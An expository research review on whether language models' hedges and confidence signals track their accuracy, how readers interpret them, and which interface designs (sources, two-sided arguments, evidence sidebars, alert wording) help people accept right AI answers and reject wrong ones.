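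The well-aimed hedges give an upper limit on how much hedging can help, because a product that could identify its wrong answers would correct them instead. The self-chosen hedges may be close to a lower limit, because the model's reported confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong on these moves (an AUC of 0.50), although the AUC reached 0.65 across the full set of recordings. Each version had only about 42 participants, who judged a recording instead of playing the game, so the smaller gaps in the table are uncertain.

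Poorly placed hedges would probably do more harm with a better model, because there would be more right answers to reject. If the acceptance rates in the table held for an AI that was right 80% of the time, people would make sound decisions in 71% of cases with the description alone and 58% with the self-chosen hedges. The actual difference would depend on how often the better model hedged.

### Readers do not share one scale

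Even a well-placed hedge may mean different things to different people. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), online workers rated how confident thousands of AI-written sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, ignoring whether the sentences were true. The table shows six examples with five ratings each.

| Sentence | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
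| "I'm positive that the founding year..." | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| A plain statement with no hedge | 70 | 85 | 78 |
| "The general consensus is that..." | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| "I would say..." | 55 | 70 | 62 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been..." | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| "I cannot confirm the specific day..." | 25 | 45 | 35 |

The last sentence contains no answer, yet one person gave it 45, the same score another person gave to "If I recall correctly, it might have been...". Nobody rated that phrase below 45, although the instructions had given "It might have been" as an example of a sentence worth 30.

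The real disagreement is probably wider than the study found. The researchers collected 50,000 ratings and, to remove careless ones, discarded those far from the average for each level of confidence, which left 12,762. They then kept only the 1,622 sentences, out of 10,000, that still had at least three ratings. This filtering would have removed honest outliers along with careless ratings. Tao and colleagues accept that either 30% or 70% could be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple."

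Disagreement on this scale can do much less harm than leaving the uncertainty out. If 55% of the claims introduced by "If I recall correctly, it might have been..." are true, a reader who takes the phrase to mean 45% or 65% gets a Brier penalty of 0.1², or 0.01. A reader who never sees the phrase and believes the claims at 95% gets a penalty of 0.4², or 0.16. The disagreement matters more when a decision depends on it, because a person who acts on anything better than an even chance would act at 65% but not at 45%.

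Speakers of different languages also interpret hedges differently. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked people in seven languages to mark the lowest and highest confidence that an AI's sentence could express. The average range for an English sentence was 39% to 61%, so a single reader typically takes a hedge to cover more than 20 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest hedges as more confident than speakers of the other five languages did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest phrases as less confident than everyone else did.

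These differences may not all come from the readers. Each language had only seven to ten raters. GPT-5 mini wrote the sentences, and native speakers did not check them in every language before the survey, so some Italian hedges may have been stronger than their English counterparts. Either way, a word-for-word translation of a hedge could change how sure an answer sounds.

### Do a model's hedges track its confidence?

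Even readers who interpret hedges perfectly gain nothing from them if the model hedges at random. Tao and colleagues tested whether models sound more confident when they are right. They asked models short factual questions, then used a small program trained on the human ratings to score how confident each answer sounded. The table shows how well these scores separated right answers from wrong ones on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions. Refusals counted as zero confidence. In the last column, the prompt also told the model to hedge precisely if it was uncertain.

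| Model | AUC, ordinary prompt | AUC, asked to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |

With the ordinary prompt, the wording of two of these models' answers gave no information about which answers were right. Adding a one-sentence instruction improved Claude Sonnet 4's hedging a great deal, so the model had usable information about its own reliability that it did not normally express. The instruction had little effect on GPT-5, although that model hedged better when allowed to reason for longer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

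A model could also use hedges consistently but in its own way. If one always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% confident, a person could learn to read its "perhaps" as 80%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions for this weaker kind of reliability. They defined the confidence that a model attaches to a hedge E as the average

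m(E) = (1/S) Σ conf(s),

where the sum runs over the S sentences s that contain E. The value of conf(s) is the model's confidence in the sentence, estimated from repeated answers as described earlier. If "perhaps" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value would be 0.8.

These private meanings were fairly stable within one set of questions. A hedge's value in that set predicted the model's confidence on new questions of the same kind with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different kind of question, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Someone who had learned what a model's "perhaps" meant in trivia could badly misjudge its confidence about science. Different hedges also had similar values, so the choice of one over another revealed little about the model's confidence.

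Most of the models reliably distinguished hedging from not hedging, but they ranked different hedges less consistently. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between the rankings on different sets of questions was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A few models' rankings stayed more consistent.

Readers seem to respond in much the same way. They mostly reject one group of phrases in the reliance table and mostly accept the other, and van der Bles's participants noticed that a number was uncertain but not how uncertain. Both sides may treat hedges as marking only two levels of certainty, even though English has dozens of words for the degrees in between.

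### Putting a known probability into words

A model may hedge badly because its estimate of the probability is wrong, or because it puts a correct estimate into the wrong words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes an experiment that removed the first problem by giving models the probabilities. The researchers simulated 100 forecasts of events such as floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights. Nine models chose from seven phrases to describe how likely each event was, and from another seven to describe how certain the forecast was.

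How likely an event is differs from how much evidence supports the estimate. Two forecasts can both put the risk of a flood at 25% when one rests on the equivalent of 50 past cases and the other on 950. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether it used stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a penalty for using only a few of the phrases. GPT-5.4, the largest commercial model in the test, scored 0.96 for likelihood and always chose the same phrase for the same forecast. Most of the smaller models did much worse.

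No model scored above 0.40 on certainty. Almost all stuck to "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the numbers, and stating the key values in the prompt didn't help. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the probabilities instead of the equivalent number of cases, so part of the failure depends on how uncertainty is defined. Even so, a strong model could translate 25% into "unlikely" but had trouble conveying how much evidence supported that figure. Readers need both pieces of information to decide whether to wait for a better forecast.

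### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Eikema and colleagues trained models to hedge according to how consistent their own answers are, rather than relying on prompts. They call the method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. For the question of when the ferry will run again, it would work as follows.

1. The model answers the question ten times. Suppose that seven answers give Monday and three give Wednesday.
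2. A program splits each answer into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step in their experiments because almost every answer made only one claim.
3. For each answer, the program works out what share of the other nine do not contradict it. For a Monday answer this is six out of nine, or 0.67, and for a Wednesday answer two out of nine, or 0.22.
4. It looks up that value in the table of hedges and their usual meanings mentioned earlier, which gives "likely" for 0.67 and "unlikely" for 0.22.
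5. Another model writes the hedge into the answer. The result is seven sentences saying that the ferry will likely resume on Monday and three saying that it is unlikely to resume on Wednesday.

The researchers did this for 5,654 trivia questions and trained the original model on the results. Nobody supplied the correct answers, so the training should change how the model expresses its beliefs but not the beliefs themselves.

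The faithfulness score measures how well a model's wording matches its confidence, with 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. OLMo 2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

But a faithful hedge can still be unhelpful. After training, 54% of the model's answers to the trivia questions carried the hedge "impossible" or "almost impossible". For example, when asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it sometimes answered that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell had. This happens because when all ten answers name different people, no answer supports another, so each gets a value near zero, and the table translates zero as "impossible". The disagreement shows only that the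 model doesn't know, and "I don't know" would tell the reader so. Eikema and colleagues scored the wording with another language model and did not test it on readers.

A model whose wording is faithful can also still be confidently wrong. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in a similar way and tested it against the correct answers. On one set of questions, its wording went from useless to fairly informative (AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.73). On the harder SimpleQA questions, AUC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and the confidence the model expressed still differed from its actual accuracy by about 75 percentage points on average.

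### When a hedge is worse than none

In the earlier example of 100 claims, readers who never saw the hedges had a Brier score of 0.1375, and hedges scattered at random made the score slightly worse. Accurate hedges can do even more damage if readers misunderstand them. Suppose that a reader believes the 60 "certainly" claims at 0.95, as they should, but the 40 hedged claims, of which 70% are true, at some other level r. Their score is

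0.1125 + 0.4 × (0.70 − r)².

Misreading the hedge slightly does little harm, but at r = 0.20 the score is 0.2125, far worse than for readers who saw no hedge. Both groups score the same at r = 0.45, because 0.45 is as far below 0.70 as 0.95 is above it.

A hedge therefore helps only if it is accurate and readers understand it roughly as intended. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" looks risky by this standard. Only 4% of people would have relied on an answer that began that way, which suggests that most of them thought it much less than 45% likely to be right. People can also decline to rely on an answer they think fairly likely, though. A model that is 70% confident would do better to write "likely" and keep "I'm not sure" for answers it rates as probably wrong.

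## Which interface choices keep readers' beliefs calibrated?

Product designers decide what surrounds even a well-chosen hedge. They can add a warning, shade the doubtful words, attach a confidence score or a source, show arguments for both sides, or have readers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Each choice may change how much people trust the text, but it succeeds here only if it also helps them accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

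The *acceptance gap* is a simple measure: the share of right answers that people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. If a warning lowers acceptance of right answers from 80% to 70% and of wrong answers from 60% to 50%, the gap stays at 20 points. Readers have become more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Warnings about AI in general

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes. In the first experiment, 603 Americans read a ChatGPT-written text, either a one-sided case for trickle-down economics (the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone) or an article on an unrelated topic. Some readers of the case saw the notice after it. Others first read either a 174-word explanation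 of how AI text can repeat human biases and invent facts, or a 169-word passage praising AI's strengths.

The explanation lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information, but the article still swayed their views on economics about as much as it swayed people who had no warning. The notice and the praise had no significant effect on general trust or on the article's influence. In a second experiment, a correction of the article's claims reduced its influence, and the explanation and correction together removed it. The team used a single article on a contested question and no accurate article for comparison, so the acceptance gap can't be calculated from the results. They show that readers can trust AI less in general without doubting the specific claim they are reading.

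*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways of presenting an LLM's advice on two sets of difficult questions. A disclaimer that stayed on screen improved appropriate reliance the most, without significantly slowing people down, but only on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check the answer, so a reminder to be careful can help. Someone reading about tax policy usually has nothing to check the text against.

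### Marking the doubtful words

Marking a single word or step as uncertain should be more useful than a general warning, because it shows readers where the doubt lies. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prewritten answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw words shaded a darker red the less probable the model had found them. The last group saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could open links or search the web.

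| Display | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Gap (points) | Final answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 51.7 | 31.0 | 65.7 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6 | 55.1 | 21.5 | 61.7 |
| Scores on reasoning steps | 82.0 | 51.9 | 30.1 | 64.6 |
| Shaded words | 88.6 | 57.3 | 31.3 | 64.8 |

None of the displays widened the gap appreciably, and the differences between the gaps were not significant. Shading the words made people accept more answers overall (73.0% against 67.4%), although marking doubt should make them accept fewer. Perhaps readers took a page with only a few red words to be mostly safe.

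The diagram also discouraged people from checking answers. Those who saw it clicked a link on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and they searched the web less too. Skipping those checks would be sensible if the scores were reliable, but the researchers had deliberately left the model's scores uncorrected, including high confidence in wrong answers. Participants therefore replaced an independent check with scores from the same model that produced the answers. Each of the three displays also used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the study cannot isolate the effect of detail.

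In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, highlighting uncertain words reduced over-reliance, but it took people more time and did not improve appropriate reliance overall. Participants' confidence also tended to rise more when they had made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI than when they had made the right one.

One problem may be the word probabilities themselves. They measure how predictable a word is, and a word can be unpredictable because three synonyms would do equally well. They can also be much higher than the model's accuracy. In the puzzle game described earlier, Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave its chosen piece an average probability of 0.97 and was right 53% of the time.

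Hedging some claims also changes how readers judge the unhedged ones. When Poelitz's team placed hedges according to the model's own doubt, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves that carried no hedge, compared with 56% of the same moves when no message had hedges. Acceptance of right moves fell from 87% to 49% when the model hedged them needlessly. These figures come from about 40 people per version and could partly be chance, but readers may well take a missing hedge as a sign that a claim is reliable.

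### Scores and icons under an answer

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of such displays, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons with matching language, or none of these.

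Confidence levels had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. High-confidence answers averaged 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones 3.62. In the version with percentages, the two levels were 85% and 30%, so a reader who took them literally would have rated the answers much further apart. Whether an answer was right also made little difference. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, even though the wrong physics answer multiplied mass by force instead of dividing.

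The researchers stress that the indicators' effects on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. A good indicator's effects should disappear then too, since nobody needs an estimate after seeing the result. A more serious limit is that the researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment measures how strongly people respond to an indicator, not whether an accurate one would improve their judgement. Trust also fell further after the reveal when the label had shown high confidence (by 0.57 points, against 0.41), so a product that displays unearned confidence may lose users' trust later.

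Interviews with eight users suggest why a score has such a weak and uneven effect. Some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a sign that the system had already checked its work. The last reading is the most dangerous because it gives people a reason not to check the answer themselves. Participants wanted to know where the number came from. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining this in the interface, but they did not test doing so.

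### Arguments, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually follow an answer with reasons for believing it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reasons against the answer help people judge it. They showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen to be too hard for most of them to solve. The AI answered four correctly. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement of its answers.

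| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Argument for it | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing arguments for and against an answer raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. They conclude that no other format did both, but in their data the reasoning summary did too, though by less. The full reasoning produced as wide a gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as the two-sided arguments did. With about 100 judgements behind each percentage, chance could easily make two such gaps differ by ten points. Two-sided arguments led people to accept the fewest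 wrong answers, so they are a promising choice where a wrong answer could do serious harm, but the study is too small to establish the benefit.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. Their 308 participants answered yes-or-no and either-or questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half the answers from Theta, a fictional AI, were correct. Its sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

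| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 3.0 |

The gap starts out negative because the researchers chose questions whose wrong answers sound plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, a statistically significant difference. With sources, readers also spent about half a minute longer on each wrong answer.

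The better format depends on how accurate the AI is. If it is right with probability a, people who see only sources answer correctly with probability 0.734a + 0.318(1 − a), and people who also see an explanation with probability 0.799a + 0.231(1 − a). The two are equal at a = 0.57. Above that, adding a persuasive explanation produces more correct answers overall because there are fewer AI errors to catch, even though it makes the remaining errors harder to notice.

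Most of the benefit of sources depends on people opening them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that difference may exist because more careful people were more likely to open sources. Chatbot answers in everyday conversations rarely include a link to open. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of chatbot answers in their collection of real conversations invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address.

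Theta's explanations sometimes contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the Brazil question, then gave populations of 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers did not plant them, so those three questions may have been easier. Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights contradictions, but they did not test it, and it would not catch errors in consistent explanations.

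### Making the reader answer first

Readers who settle on their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, built this step into a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On the collaborative questions, each human team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

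The teams generally used the AI suggestions well, missing 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion and being misled 1.7% of the time. The share of inaccurate answers also fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. But teams could get stuck on a wrong first answer, and when one AI agreed with it, they missed 64.5% of such opportunities. Confidence scores helped little with disagreements, because choosing between the human and AI answers by the model's confidence was barely better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more useful, and helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

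Every team answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, so we cannot tell from the tournament whether answering first improved anything. The players were also experts, with informed answers to compare with the AI's. A traveller has no prior opinion about when the ferry will sail, so guessing first would give them nothing useful to compare with the AI's answer.

A lighter step is to prompt people to think critically. Smith School of Business' *Can this new way to fight misinformation work* describes an experiment in which some participants unscrambled words about truth and deception before seeing evidence against a false claim. The evidence improved their judgement much more after this exercise, and neither high-quality evidence nor the exercise was enough alone. A word puzzle is impractical before a phone alert, but a one-tap question such as "Do you think this is true?" might have a similar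 effect, since rating claims on first reading removed the repetition effect in the experiments on product claims. This is untested for notifications.

### An evidence display with a hand-set signal

The largest improvement in any of these experiments came from a sidebar that Zhang, Huang and colleagues designed to show how much outside evidence supports a text (*Beyond "Made with AI"*, 2026). For a well-supported text, the sidebar shows the heading "High / Verified", a count such as 5 of 5 claims, and the names of the sources.

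The researchers recruited 81 people online, excluding experts in the topics. Each participant read three short summaries, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were accurate, while the researchers had invented others in the same scholarly tone, including one about a non-existent "Hua Dynasty". Each participant saw one summary without a label, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with the sidebar.

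| Display | Fabricated text | True text | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Evidence sidebar | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Without a sidebar showing how well each summary was supported, people could not tell true summaries from invented ones. With the sidebar, their ratings of the two differed by 4.15 points, or 1.82 standard deviations. However, the researchers set the sidebar by hand, without software to check the texts, so that it showed full support beside every true summary and none beside every invented one. The 4.15-point difference therefore measures how far people follow a display that is always right.

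The design also confounded displays with topics. The sidebar appeared beside a fabrication only for matcha, and the banner only for quantum computing. Altay and Gilardi's much larger experiments found that an AI label lowered belief in true and false headlines about equally, so the banner's gap of 1.66 may be partly due to the topics.

A real product would need an automatic score, and Zhang and colleagues built one:

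D = (1 − P) · tanh( (1/β) Σ (Σ w)^λ ).

The calculation has four steps.

1. A language model splits the text into separate claims.
2. For each claim, the program searches the web and takes the top three results. Each result gets a weight w, which is the site's reputation (1 for government sites, universities, Wikipedia and major news outlets, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, 0.5 for the rest) times the cube of the share of the claim's key names that appear in the search extract. An extract with half of the names counts for only an eighth.
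3. The inner sum adds the weights for one claim and raises the total to the power λ = 1.2, which favours claims with several good sources. The outer sum adds up the claims, and dividing by β = 5 and applying the function tanh squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
4. The model answers the same question five times, and P is the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other. If 2 of the 10 pairs conflict, the score falls by a fifth.

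Zhang and colleagues call the score "provenance density", but the formula does not divide by the number of claims. Five claims with three perfect sources each give a score of 0.999 if the model's answers agree. Adding five invented claims with no sources does not change the evidence part of the score. False claims could therefore go unnoticed in a text that also contains well-known facts.

The researchers tested the score on 200 answers by GPT-4o mini, 41 of which another model judged false. The AUC was 0.535 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.64), where 0.5 is chance. The evidence part alone scored 0.470, because many web pages support popular misconceptions. The contradiction check alone scored 0.601. It did much better on 50 questions about recent events (0.918), but only three of those answers were false. Checking took 17 to 26 seconds per answer, too long for a live chat.

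### What a weak detector does to a strong display

The two results can be combined. Suppose a product turns the score into a "high" or "low" sidebar, and that readers respond as they did in the study. If true texts get "high" with probability h and false texts with probability f, the average gap between ratings of true and false texts is (h − f) × 4.15. For a two-level signal, h − f equals 2 × AUC − 1, so

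gap = (2 × AUC − 1) × 4.15.

A perfect detector gives the full 4.15 points. An AUC of 0.535 gives 0.07 × 4.15, or about 0.3.

The harm is easier to see in the Brier score. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, readers believe a text at 0.81 when the sidebar shows "high" and at 0.39 when it shows "low". The calculation assumes that half the texts are true, that "high" and "low" appear equally often, and that readers with no display believe everything at 0.60, the average of the first row in the table. Without the display, their score is 0.261. A perfect detector improves it to 0.096, but the real detector worsens it to 0.289, because readers change their beliefs a lot in response to a signal that contains almost no information. The display breaks even at an AUC of about 0.60, which is roughly the AUC of the contradiction check.

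These figures assume that readers never learn to discount a bad sidebar. Some would, especially if they often found out it was wrong. The trivia teams silenced AI teammates that kept giving wrong answers, though usually later than they should have.

The same reasoning applies to any confidence display, including shaded words, percentages and hedges. Its value depends on how well the signal separates right from wrong and how strongly readers respond to it. Experiments in which researchers set the signal by hand, as Poelitz's team did by placing hedges on known errors, measure only the response. A prominent display increases both the benefit of a good signal and the harm of a poor one, whereas the small labels in Warren's experiment would have little effect either way. Developers should therefore test the detector on questions their own users ask before deciding how prominent to make the display.

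Any display based on a model's uncertainty will miss some errors. When Poelitz's team added lookalike pieces to the puzzle board, GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 19% to 50% but its uncertainty barely changed, because it was almost as confident when it chose the wrong piece as when it chose the right one.

The table compares the designs by what they did for readers' judgement.

| Choice | Evidence | Effect | Cost |
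|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Spearing and colleagues; *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | Less trust in AI but the same influence from a misleading article; better reliance on one of two question sets | Almost none |
| Correction of a specific claim | Spearing and colleagues | Less influence from the misleading article | Someone must know the claim is false |
| Shaded words | Villavicencio and colleagues; *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | Conflicting: more acceptance of all answers in one study, less over-reliance in the other | More time in one study |
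| Scores on reasoning steps | Villavicencio and colleagues | No wider gap | Fewer outside checks |
| Confidence label or percentage | Warren and colleagues | Small shift in belief; effect on judgement untested | Readers disagree about its meaning |
| Arguments for and against | Palod and colleagues | Fewest wrong answers accepted, in a small study | More to read |
| Real, relevant sources | Kim and colleagues | Gap rose from −11 to 5 points | Time; most people never clicked |
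| Answering first | Gor and colleagues | Benefit untested, no comparison group | Effort; wrong first answers can harden |
| Evidence sidebar | Zhang and colleagues | Gap of 4.15 points when set by hand, about 0.3 predicted with the real detector | 17–26 seconds per answer |

The evidence for improving readers' judgement is strongest for showing sources and considerably weaker for presenting arguments on both sides. Both take space and time to read, so neither suits a lock screen.

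### One finding in 90 characters

In an invented example, a trial of 120 people suggests that a new nasal spray shortens colds by about a day, and the researchers put the chance that the effect is real at 70%. A phone alert about the finding can have at most 90 characters.

The table's predictions assume that readers give an unhedged alert a 0.95 probability of being true, as in the earlier example of 100 claims. Readers are assumed to take "may" as 0.55, the average rating that Tao's participants gave to a sentence with "might have been", and to take a percentage literally. A quarter of readers are assumed to tap, the rate at which Kim's participants opened a source when they had one, and those who tap end up with a belief of 0.70. The last column is the Brier penalty, (b − 0.70)², where b is the reader's belief, if 70% of such findings are true.

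| Version | Alert | Characters | Predicted belief | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge dropped | New nasal spray shortens colds by a day | 39 | 0.95 | 0.063 |
| Hedge in the verb | New nasal spray may shorten colds by a day | 42 | 0.55 | 0.023 |
| Uncertainty in a number | 70% chance that new nasal spray shortens colds by a day | 55 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Caveat behind a tap | New nasal spray shortens colds by a day. Tap for caveats | 56 | 0.95, or 0.70 after a tap | 0.047 |

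Changing "may shorten" to "shortens" saves only three characters, so lack of space doesn't justify dropping the hedge. "May" should lower readers' belief in the claim, though probably too much for a finding with 70% confidence. "Probably shortens" would match that confidence better and keep the text to 48 characters. "Can shorten" would be a mistake because readers take "can" as a causal claim.

The number has the lowest predicted penalty, but only if readers interpret it as intended. Some might think the spray works for 70% of people, a misreading similar to those in Warren's interviews. In the studies of statistics, readers noticed a numerical range in some experiments and apparently overlooked it in others. The 70% also has to be reliable, because a figure from a detector that performs near chance would only add false precision.

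If the caveat is behind a tap, most readers see the same sentence as in the first version. Assuming that a quarter of readers open it is generous for a phone. Participants in Kim's study were doing a task that asked for correct answers, while the people Pew tracked clicked a link inside Google's summaries on 1% of visits. At that rate, the penalty is practically the same as with no caveat.

Nobody has run this comparison. Researchers would need to choose findings whose outcomes they already know, randomly assign the four wordings, and ask each reader only how likely the finding is to be true. The study should also include a condition with no alert, since an editor might reasonably wait for a larger trial.

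### Writing an answer that will be shortened

A chatbot's developer cannot control how a phone or a search page changes the chatbot's answer, but can train the model to write answers that still convey their uncertainty when shortened. Caveats usually come at the end, which looks like the worst place for them. In the house plant answer from Warren's materials, the high-confidence wording, "Plant experts agree", opened the text, and the low-confidence wording, advice to double-check, came after the sign-off. A summariser that keeps the opening and drops the end would cut that advice.

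An interface can put the uncertainty inside the main claim, as in "The ferry will probably resume on Monday", instead of adding a sentence about possible changes at the end. This should help when a display cuts text off. It helps less when a model rewrites the text, because many of the hedges that models removed in Belem's experiments were already inside the main claim, such as "may be strongest". Percentages may also be lost, since they were among the first details to disappear in the relay experiment.

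A more robust approach might be to make the uncertainty the main point of the sentence. If the answer opens with "The ferry's return date is still uncertain, with Monday the earliest", a summariser has to write a new sentence to remove the doubt. Another approach is to replace an uncertain claim about the world with a certain one about the evidence. "The operator plans to resume on Monday" stays true even if the ferry does not sail, and so does the shortened "Operator plans Monday ferry". The model could also write its own one-line version for display, including the hedge, so that no second model has to produce one. All of these approaches are untested. A researcher could easily test them by passing the same answers, written in each way, through several summarisers and counting the hedges that survive. Instructing the summariser to preserve the level of certainty also helps, though not reliably.

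Product teams could also keep the model's confidence as separate data attached to the text, so each screen could show it in a suitable form. Zhang and colleagues suggest running slow evidence checks in the background while people read. Neither idea has been tested on readers, and both depend on an estimate good enough to be worth showing.

AI developers' published rules give general guidance on when models should express uncertainty. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranked answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. It advised models to mention uncertainty that would or should affect what the user does. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around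 five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and had retired much of the detailed style guidance. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also counts deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty, which rules out hedging everything.

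Publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. GPT-5 came out months after OpenAI published its order of preference, yet in Tao's tests the ordinary wording of its answers to hard questions did not indicate which were right. The advice to consider how uncertainty would affect what the user does is also hard to follow, because the model seldom knows the user's plans. "Probably Monday" may be enough for a tourist with a free week but far too vague for someone with a flight to catch. Both companies' rules apply only to the answers their own models write. When a phone maker's model shortens one of those answers for the lock screen, the phone maker decides whether the "probably" stays.
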